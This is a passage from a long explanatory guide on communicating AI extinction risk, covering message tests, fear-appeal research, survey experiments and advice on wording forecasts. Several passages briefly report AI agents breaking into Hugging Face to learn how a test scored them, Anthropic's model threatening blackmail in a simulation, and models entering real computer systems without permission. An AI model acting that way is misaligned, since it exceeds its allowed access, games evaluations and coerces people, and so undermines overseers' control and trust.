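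Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this for three psychological reasons. The first is exponential growth bias, which makes a fast takeover by AI feel unrealistic. The second comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from reminders of death by dismissing them and clinging to what they already believe. The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information that connects to their own lives. Most adults have had a job and all of them have been children, so they can relate to risks to jobs and children more easily than to an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

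They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk, but stayed very low even then. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

The message test is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests, because it only ranked messages against one another and had no control group that saw no message. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether any of the 18 messages, high or low, would move people to act. The test also recorded what people said would move them, not whether they signed anything. The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and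 often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Much also depends on the wording. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which was otherwise about zero. If one sentence can change a theme's result that much, three sentences can't represent every way of talking about extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security helped them. Another possible reason is that people respond to a catastrophe when they can see how it would happen.

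The authors had mixed interests in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey, and the paper presents the test as validation. People who already favour a theme may write better sentences for it without meaning to. But the authors say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act on AI, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction theme to do worse. They also say they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management applies to messages about AI.

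Evidence from other subjects gives that part of their argument only modest support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments on frightening messages, most of them about health. Of the 248 samples, 89 had seen a message that mentioned death. None of the researchers' predictions from terror management theory held up. Messages that mentioned death did have a smaller effect on the same day (0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't), as one would expect if people were pushing the thought away. But the margins of error overlap, and the effect was still positive, so people can evidently hear that something might kill them and act on it.

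The self-reference argument is stronger, but if it is right, the ranking may not last. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion even though hardly any of its viewers had experienced a nuclear attack. They attribute its success to familiar images of Hiroshima and living memories of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, an AI incident that people can picture should make warnings of catastrophe easier to take in. Nine months after the message test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the story seems to have had that effect in Engagious's dial tests.

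### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction talk often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

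Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, all five were about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

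The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing, in points on the scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four could look true by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so the researchers also ran a stricter test that allows for this. An asterisk marks results that pass it.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
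|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it. The only result that supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed the stricter threshold and didn't reappear in June with a larger sample.

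Hoes is not enthusiastic about extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post written from the existential-risk side, criticizes Hoes's own announcement of the results for calling such fears "sci-fi doom". The post still accepts the finding because any bias would have pushed the results the other way.

The experiments measured people's opinions minutes after they read a few headlines, but critics are often worried about the effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human-like, points out that the result is little evidence about that effect. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a regulator that hires ten specialists in loss of control may have no money left for ten who study biased hiring software. Finding out whether that has happened requires evidence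 about budgets and agendas, which surveys of the public can't provide.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, which fits the message test. The two studies are compatible because a warning about extinction can raise people's estimate of the danger even if they say a warning about jobs would be more likely to make them act.

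### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a signed, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) then asked a new sample whether they agreed and had them explain their answers in their own words. In this sample, 31% disagreed.

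| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The percentages cover roughly 340 people, and some gave more than one reason. Some of the objections about other problems probably arose because the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people responded that AI wasn't as bad. Others named climate change, which the statement hadn't mentioned. Younger people gave this kind of reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%). Moss and Sleegers note that someone who rejects the comparison may still support action on AI, so a speaker might do better to describe the danger without ranking it against anything.

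People who said "not yet" often reasoned that because AI couldn't wipe anyone out in 2023, there was no reason to worry about it in 2023. One respondent mentioned being unable to get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation properly. This argument leaves out the time needed to prepare, which a speaker can explain without predicting a date. For example, a law takes years to write and enforce, and it is no use if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control.

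Several of those who expected people to stay in control said, mistakenly, that AI only does what its programmers tell it to do. Speakers can now answer that nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, an example that didn't exist in 2023. Very few people explicitly dismissed the statement as science fiction, though others may have meant much the same when they said that extinction wouldn't happen.

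Three years later, the "not yet" objection has held up worst, at least as a description of what AI can do. The view that other problems matter more has held up much better. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, even most voters who expected AI to cause human extinction ranked other issues higher.

### The case for saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who respond to results like these by talking about milder risks are making a mistake. He wrote the essay shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence.

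Soares thinks that if you mention extinction as though it were an embarrassing opinion, listeners will treat it as one. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, whom he had urged to speak their minds, suggested only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping people out within three years.

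His other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to mention extinction explicitly and ask for tougher rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, arguing that politicians debated regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry because nothing in the bill suggested that AI was different. He says people who believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for a yearly report, and that listeners notice the mismatch and suspect a hidden motive.

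Soares admits that he and the drafter each read the same events as support for what they already thought. His newer evidence is how the book was received. He asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This shows that serious people with no stake in AI can hear the bluntest version of the argument without being put off, but not that bluntness persuades a typical audience. He reached some of his endorsers through friends of friends, most of the elected officials he asked declined to comment, and he has no milder book to compare it with.

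Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the real problem is, which you can do politely. Someone who is very worried about superintelligence but tells a senator only that terrorists might misuse AI doesn't meet this standard. Neither does someone who thinks the danger is large but says it is worth attention "even if" the chance is tiny. A reader commenting on the essay explained that this last argument does particular harm because people often hear that high stakes require them to act on some remote possibility, and they have learned to ignore such appeals.

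Another commenter accepted most of this but warned against treating a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. The commenter usually signals which claims are easier to accept, and considers it much easier to accept that AI is a very big deal than that an AI might want to take what we have.

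The argument from honesty doesn't depend on Soares's anecdotes. A speaker who campaigns on children's safety mainly because they fear extinction, and doesn't say so, risks losing the audience's trust. Opponents will find out, and listeners will then reinterpret everything else the speaker has said. But a speaker who worries about both jobs and extinction can open with jobs and still pass Soares's test, as long as they raise extinction before the end. The same advice applies to people with milder views. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% should say 2%, even if a larger number would move the audience more.

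### What a campaign on near-term harms would win

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope public pressure over jobs and children will produce rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause, but they don't claim that concerns about AI will do the same. The most serious objection to their strategy, which they acknowledge, is that a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots or content warnings, measures that would calm the public but do nothing about superintelligence.

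They list the measures that they think would carry over, and these differ in how well they would do so:

- **Testing before release.** A law passed after a child's death would probably cover products that children can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a company's own test, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have missed them.
- **Legal liability.** This makes companies careful about harms they expect to pay for. It is a weaker incentive against a disaster after which there would be no courts.
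- **Independent audits.** These would help with both kinds of danger if auditors can examine unreleased models, and much less if they see only finished products.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** This carries over best, because an employee can report a hidden danger of any size.

A campaign about extinction could fail to win any laws, because politicians may not act on an issue their voters rank low. Asking for less doesn't guarantee success either, since California's SB 1047 was vetoed even after it had been weakened. One option is to choose the policy first, and then the harm that best supports it. If a speaker thinks the most useful rule against loss of control would be outside inspection of unreleased models, the near-term harm that best supports it is cyberattacks by AI agents. Chatbots that befriend teenagers are a real problem, and may get a warmer response, but a campaign about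 them leads naturally to a different law.

### How frightening messages work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a danger, such as a warning on a cigarette packet. The most widely used theory of how fear appeals succeed or fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in 1992. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that a listener makes, one after the other.

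1. The listener judges the threat. How bad would it be, and could it happen to me? If the answer to either question is reassuring, the listener stops paying attention and the message does nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, the listener judges what Witte calls efficacy. Does the recommended action work, and could I carry it out?
3. If the listener thinks that something can be done, they set about controlling the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen buys sunscreen.
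4. If the listener thinks that nothing can be done, they control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, decide that the warning was exaggerated, or get angry with whoever gave it.

The size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their belief in a remedy determines whether they respond well or give up. Witte calls the moment when the threat begins to outweigh the remedy the critical point. Someone who moderately believes in the remedy will respond well to a growing threat until that point, and then give up.

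Witte proposed a simple way to tell which side of the point a person is on. A questionnaire asks about threat and efficacy, and the researcher converts each total to a standard score, which says how far the person is above or below the group's average. The difference is

$$D = z_{\text{efficacy}} - z_{\text{threat}}$$

A positive $D$ predicts that the person will deal with the danger, and a negative one that they will deal with their fear. In Witte's example, which uses raw scores, a person who scores 22 for the threat of AIDS and 7 for belief in condoms gets -15, and would probably rather not think about it. A person with the same threat score and 23 for condoms gets +1. Two small trials on students gave the formula early support, although Witte called them preliminary. Standard scores compare people only with one another, so about half of any group will come out negative. The formula can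 show which half of an audience is more despairing, but not whether the audience as a whole has given up.

Extinction from AI looks like a hard case for this theory because the threat is as severe as any could be and an ordinary listener can't do much about it. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told a reporter he could do nothing to control AI, would score clearly negative on Witte's scale. Radon is the opposite case. Testing a house for radon is cheap and fixing the problem is fairly easy, but most people ignored the warnings because they didn't think their own home was at risk.

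Witte's theory was built for dangers that people can deal with in private, so it fits politics awkwardly. Witte counts angry protest by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear rather than the danger, yet protest may be the most effective thing they can do about the danger. Under the model, a warning about AI has failed if it makes people angry with AI companies, but a campaigner may want that anger.

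### What the experiments on fear found

The largest test of the theory, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. The table shows the average effect of a frightening message on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, compared with a milder message or none. As with the climate experiments, the last column converts each effect into the chance that someone who saw the message scores higher than someone who didn't.

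| Type of message | Effect (*d*) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 58% |
| Says that something can be done | 0.43 | 62% |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 | 56% |
| Asks for a single action | 0.43 | 62% |
| Asks for a repeated action | 0.21 | 56% |

Witte was right that the remedy matters, since messages that offered one had about twice the effect. But messages without one still worked a little on average, and the researchers found no type of message or audience for which fear backfired. This contradicts a warning that practitioners often repeat. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for writers of health messages, says that a frightening message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

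But an average can hide failures. In one of the smallest studies, a message urging people to seek help had an effect of 1.40 when it made seeking help seem easy and -0.60 when it made it seem hard. Both figures are very rough, since each comes from only 22 people, including the comparison group, but the negative one, if real, would mean the message backfired. Overall, fear without a remedy usually does less good and may occasionally do harm.

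Highly frightening messages also did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, so a speaker who has already said that AI might kill everyone gains little by describing how. Telling people that they were personally at risk did seem to help. Messages that stressed both the severity of a danger and the listener's exposure to it had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only severity.

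Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons of the effects of fear appeals on people's intentions and behavior. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference. Experiments have rarely varied these two claims separately, so the finding isn't settled. But it is encouraging for anyone explaining AI risk, because listeners can believe that a safety law would work without feeling powerful.

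However, about 80% of the messages concerned health. For the 11 comparisons on the environment and society, the closest subject to AI, the effect was only 0.06, or about a 52% chance of a higher score. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found an effect of 0.24 for a similar category, but they counted attitudes as well, and the margin of error was wide. A condom protects the person who buys it, but someone who writes to a politician about the climate or AI does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit, so frightening them is likely to achieve less.

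### Fear, hope and support for regulation

The Oxford master's dissertation that linked credibility to perceived risk also tested fear-based messages about AI. Its author, who signs the summary as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

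The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. On a scale of 1 to 7, the share who chose the highest rating rose from 2% in the control group to 9%, and the share who chose the lowest fell by two-thirds. Readers found the article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. Support was most closely associated with the belief that regulation would be effective, which the hopeful article encouraged more. Readers who felt more afraid were also more supportive.

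Support for a six-month pause in AI development, however, rose most after the frightening article, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense if people think a pause is for emergencies and regulation is for manageable problems. A speaker who wants a pause may weaken their case by reassuring the audience that safety work is going well.

The hopeful and frightening articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject, though nobody checked whether they did. The dissertation has other limits that the author acknowledges, including too many tests without firm predictions. It used only one article for each emotion, as a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. People also decided for themselves how effective regulation would be, and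 those who already liked it may have been quicker to believe it works. If so, persuading others that it works might have less effect than the figures suggest.

### What a warning leaves behind when it asks for nothing

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll Witte cites, taken near the French nuclear sites of Chinon and Civaux, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity.

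Ending a talk about extinction with the odds of extinction is a similar mistake. Some listeners will leave frightened with nothing to do about it, and Witte's theory predicts that they are likely to change the subject or decide that the speaker was exaggerating. Deciding that the speaker was exaggerating is more damaging for a campaign, because those listeners will probably hear the next warning as exaggeration too.

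Witte advises speakers to spend their time on the remedy when an audience is already frightened, since the threat needs no more emphasis. For people who think AI has nothing to do with them, the speaker has to establish the threat first, or the remedy will seem pointless. An audience may contain both groups, and the speaker can find out which is larger by asking a question at the start, such as whether people think anything can be done about AI.

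The request should probably be small and specific. In Tannenbaum's data, messages asking for a single action were about twice as effective as those asking for a lasting change in behaviour, though the two kinds may have differed in other ways. Asking people to contact a representative this week about one named bill fits that finding better than asking them to stay informed.

A speaker will find it harder to say honestly that the action works. Doctors can say how much a vaccine reduces the risk of tetanus, but nobody can say how much any law would reduce the risk of extinction, and a speaker who claims to know will lose the trust of more careful listeners. The speaker can point to smaller things that have happened, such as METR's review of Anthropic, which shows that outside inspection of an AI company is possible. The speaker can then say who would have to make such inspections compulsory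 and what listeners could ask of them.

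## Writing an explanation a stranger can follow

Once a speaker knows what the audience believes, which danger to raise and what to ask for, somebody has to write the explanation. It might be a two-minute answer, a leaflet or a newspaper article, but the same six steps work for all of them:

1. Choose one claim.
2. State it in words the listener already uses.
3. Show something the listener can check.
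4. Separate what today's models do from what future ones might do.
5. Say how sure you are, and whose judgement it is.
6. Say what somebody could do about it.

Experienced writers still get these wrong. Linch (2026), a blogger who has helped fund AI safety research, reviewed earlier introductions to AI risk and listed their common faults: too many details, complicated analogies, replies to arguments among insiders, remarks about how the article differs from others, a tone that resembles science fiction, and jargon. Linch then wrote an introduction meant to avoid all six, but admitted that it still had too many details, replies to insiders' arguments, and some jargon.

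### One claim, in plain words

Linch's article, *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), makes four claims. Big technology companies are building AI that will beat people at nearly every task that matters to the economy or to war. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world instead of just answering questions. Nobody can specify what goals they will have or verify what they will do. This could end very badly.

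Linch planned an article of 1,000 to 1,200 words around those few short sentences but wrote about 2,500, including an aside about bats that died in the first Gulf War.

An argument with several parts is also harder to accept, even if each part seems likely. Suppose a listener thinks each of the first three claims is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the listener can reasonably doubt the conclusion. In a short conversation it is better to argue for the one claim the audience doubts.

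The jargon most likely to mislead readers looks like ordinary English. Most people know "alignment" as a car repair and an "agent" as someone who sells houses. A writer can usually replace such a word with a description of the thing, though this makes the sentence longer. For example, "alignment is unsolved" can become "nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable AI does what we want".

Replies to absent opponents tend to begin with "Contrary to what some people say" or "None of this requires AI to be conscious". Readers who had never thought about machine consciousness now have a new doubt, and may feel they have walked in on someone else's argument. But some objections are the reader's own. Several people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement believed that AI only does what its programmers tell it to do, so that belief deserves an answer. Linch thinks the best answers come so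 early and so quietly that readers don't notice them. Here, it would be enough to mention at the start that companies train AI on examples and don't write its behaviour line by line.

### Does it matter whether AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI hype often object to phrases such as "the model thinks", which seem to credit a program with a mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026, the researchers asked Americans with no computer science background for their views on AI, gave each three articles to read, and asked again. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants in five groups.

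Four groups read neutral explanations, either of large language models or of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like Netflix and Amazon. For each subject, one group read a version with human-like language and another read a version without it. The first version described models that "think" and make decisions, while the second described only the mechanisms. The fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited extracts about AI's dangers, taken from a report on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened blackmail.

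Hou and colleagues compared 13 opinions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. They counted a value above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. With the two subjects combined, they found moderate evidence that human-like wording made no meaningful difference to 12 of the 13 opinions. The result for the other opinion was inconclusive.

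The warnings changed some opinions. The table shows average answers on five-point scales, where a lower number means a gloomier view of AI's effect on society, less faith in safety testing, or less agreement that people could lose control.

| Opinion | Warning group, before | Warning group, after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | -0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
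| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | -0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People could lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | -0.14 | -0.29 to -0.75 |

The Bayes factor for a change was about 147,000 for the first opinion and 37 for the second. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement fell in every group, but the researchers asked different questions about control before and after, and the later ones were more extreme, such as whether people might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell least among those who had read the warnings, so the warnings may have worked here too, although Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison. The warnings didn't change people's views on who is responsible when AI does harm, or on whether it will replace workers.

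So a writer needn't worry much that "the AI decided" will frighten readers, at least in one sitting. Years of such language might have more effect, but an experiment lasting under an hour can't test that. Accuracy is a better reason for choosing a verb. "The agents broke in to learn how the test scored them" describes something investigators established. "The agents were desperate to win" describes feelings that nobody has shown they have, and a sceptic will rightly object.

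### Something the listener can check

*The simplest case for AI catastrophe* mentions that in a 2022 survey, the typical AI researcher expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple functions in Python, a common programming language, until 2027. A reader asked for the source, because the coding tool GitHub Copilot could already write simple functions in 2021. Linch had a source but left it out because explaining it would have taken more than a sentence. The point may well be right, but a fact that takes a paragraph to defend doesn't suit a short explanation.

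The Riemann proof and the break-in at Hugging Face are better choices because anyone can look them up in a minute, but they support different claims. The proof is evidence of ability but not of danger. The break-in is evidence that AI agents may take harmful steps nobody asked for, even if they aren't superintelligent.

The usual mistake at this step is to give too many examples. If a speaker lists five incidents, a sceptical listener will look up the one that sounds least likely and judge the other four by it.

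### Today's models and future ones

The sentence "AI can break into companies, and it can wipe us out" uses "can" both for something that has happened and for something that some researchers fear. Listeners who notice will wonder what else the speaker has blurred, and others may think that the chatbot on their phone could kill them.

Descriptions of experiments need the same care. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes both simulated misbehaviour by Anthropic's models and three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which the models got into real computer systems. An accurate sentence about any of these includes the conditions under which it happened.

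| Event | Conditions | A fair way to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models attempted blackmail | A made-up scenario, designed to see what the models would do | "In a simulation, the AI tried to blackmail someone." |
| Anthropic's models got into real computer systems | Tests with the normal cybersecurity safeguards off, in environments that people had set up wrongly | "During a test with its safeguards off, the AI got into real computers without permission." |
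| AI takes control away from people | None, because it hasn't happened | "Some researchers fear that a future AI could do this." |

Leaving out the conditions behind a warning makes a better story, but the story suffers if the audience later learns about them from someone else. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* included them when it reported Evan Hubinger's warning. It explained that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's, and that the worrying behaviour in the company's experiments came from controlled tests, while still making clear why he was worried about future models.

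### Stories, details and analogies

People often advise speakers to tell a story about one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this advice that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The team wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants came from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading it.

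Concern rose after every story, and rose more after those with a single victim. Readers found these stories more vivid, which accounted for nearly all of the extra concern. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports, so a story about one person can also work for a danger that hasn't happened yet.

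The advantage of a single-victim story was only 0.06 points on the measure of concern. A rough calculation from the reported significance level suggests that a random reader of a victim story had at most about a 53% chance of being more concerned than a random reader of a statistical one. The study also had no group that read nothing about AI, so part of the rise in concern after every story may come from asking people about their concern twice.

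Details can also make a story less believable. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on subjects other than AI, in which people wrote a story about their own lives with a language model suggesting how to continue. In one experiment (1,007 people), cuts to science funding led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist in the story. In the other (894 people), a cyberattack on satellites disrupted an ordinary day. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the risk feel closer by about the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Support for the related policies rose by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

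The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. It helped some people picture the consequences, but others thought the number was absurd. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the biggest complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the experiment where opinions moved more, so an implausible detail doesn't necessarily ruin a message, but each detail gives listeners something to reject. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A story about one victim of an AI scam may distract listeners in the same way, unless the speaker explains what allowed the scam to happen.

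Published extinction scenarios have this problem in an extreme form. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* quotes several. In *AI 2027*, an AI spreads silent biological weapons through major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Another scenario involves ordinary war and mould made of mirror-image molecules. There may be good reasons for each step, but to a newcomer these scenarios sound like film plots.

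Some writers on AI risk ask whether their mother would believe a scenario, so they leave out engineered plagues, boiling oceans and an AI that can talk anybody into anything. They prefer a story that starts with familiar human behaviour, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because they are greedy or afraid of falling behind.

The test is good for choosing an opening, but it measures how likely a danger sounds, which can differ from how likely it is. Biological weapons fail the test, yet some informed people consider them the most realistic danger, and natural pandemics show how vulnerable people are to disease. A speaker who is mainly worried about engineered disease should say so, and explain it with a real pandemic instead of an invented scenario. Someone with no particular method in mind can leave it unspecified. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial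 danger* recommends assuming as little as possible, partly because warning about the wrong danger may make people pay less attention to the real one.

Analogies fail when they need their own explanation. In a well-known one, someone tells an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells. Insiders see at once that an AI able to do this would have enormous power over the physical world, but most other people don't. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests a plainer picture, in which AI systems earn money, use it to rent more computers and run billions of copies of themselves. In conversation, it may be enough to ask whether the listener has ever played a game against someone far better and lost without being able to say which move was to blame.

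### Putting a number on a guess

Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This is a minimum probability that everyone dies within ten years. Headlines changed it almost immediately. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) dropped the "greater than" sign. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) attributed the estimate correctly in the article, but its headline credited Coxon and changed the deadline to 2030.

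By changing the deadline, the headline more than doubled the implied yearly danger. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but over the four years and a few months to the end of 2030 it is about 2.4% a year.

When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check by recording whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. Nobody can check Hubinger's number this way, because extinction would happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. His number expresses how strongly he believes it will happen, so extinction would surprise him as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

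Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks that people should stop putting numbers on AI existential risk. Most non-technical listeners, and many journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. The complaint about how people hear the number is fair, but leaving it out causes other problems. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites decades of research in which people put very different numbers on words such as "likely". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) agrees that the meaning of such words varies widely, but adds that people less comfortable with numbers often misread percentages. Even Yann LeCun, who calls any estimate a wild guess, gave listeners a rough idea of the size of the risk when he said, according to Axios,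 that AI doom was a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Saying only that AI "could" kill everyone doesn't convey how large the risk is. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of things that cause cancer, and many people were alarmed. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* attributes much of that alarm to confusing whether something can cause cancer with how much it raises the risk.

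It is probably best to say whose estimate a number is, what it covers and how far others disagree. For example: "Hubinger's personal guess is that there is more than a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years. Some researchers put it below one in a hundred, and nobody can measure it." The words "personal guess" belong in the same clause as the number, because a journalist could easily cut a caveat that comes two sentences later without meaning any harm.

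Some campaigners would leave out the caveats until the public is paying attention, because they think a careful warning does no good if nobody notices it. Linch took a milder view and cut many caveats to make the article pleasant to read. Yet one reader who was writing a rebuttal of the case for AI doom praised the article for saying that things "can" end badly instead of "will". One clear statement of doubt is enough for such a reader and is much easier to read than "possibly" in every paragraph.

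### When a forecast fails

Overstating a forecast hurts a speaker's credibility later, if the forecast fails. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker knows the subject, and the speaker says that AI will certainly take most office jobs by 2028. If it doesn't, the listener has to consider how likely an expert was to make that mistake. Say that when experts claim to be certain, they are wrong 5% of the time, while bluffers are wrong half the time. The odds that the speaker is an expert then fall by a factor of ten, from 1:1 to 1:10, which is about a 9% chance.

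If the speaker had called the same outcome 60% likely, real experts would be wrong about 40% of the time. The listener's odds that the speaker knew the subject would fall only from 1 to 0.8, which is a 44% chance. The percentages are made up, but any reasonable choice gives the same pattern.

Real listeners seem to give a speaker's past accuracy more weight than the speaker's confidence, though they don't calculate like this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin on people taking advice from AI. The AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its advice was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Human speakers may differ from AI advisers, so this is only suggestive.

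A forecast of extinction within ten years cannot be proved wrong until the ten years are up. Speakers usually make nearer predictions too, about jobs or the date of some breakthrough, and listeners will judge the extinction forecast by those. Everyone gets some of them wrong, and it helps to say so before a critic does. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* responds to readers who had asked why recent posts sounded more worried. Three years earlier, the blog had argued that language models were not yet a threat to humanity because all they could do was talk to people. The new post explains what the old one got wrong and which part the author still defends, so readers can see that new evidence changed the author's mind.

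### What somebody could do

Warnings work better when they offer a remedy, but writers often offer only a rousing last line, such as "humanity must wake up", without specifying who should do what. *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* lists regulation, public pressure, safety research and an international slowdown, then ends by calling on everyone to do the hard work of securing the future. A short piece works better if it names one measure and the people who could bring it about.

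### A poor paragraph and a better one

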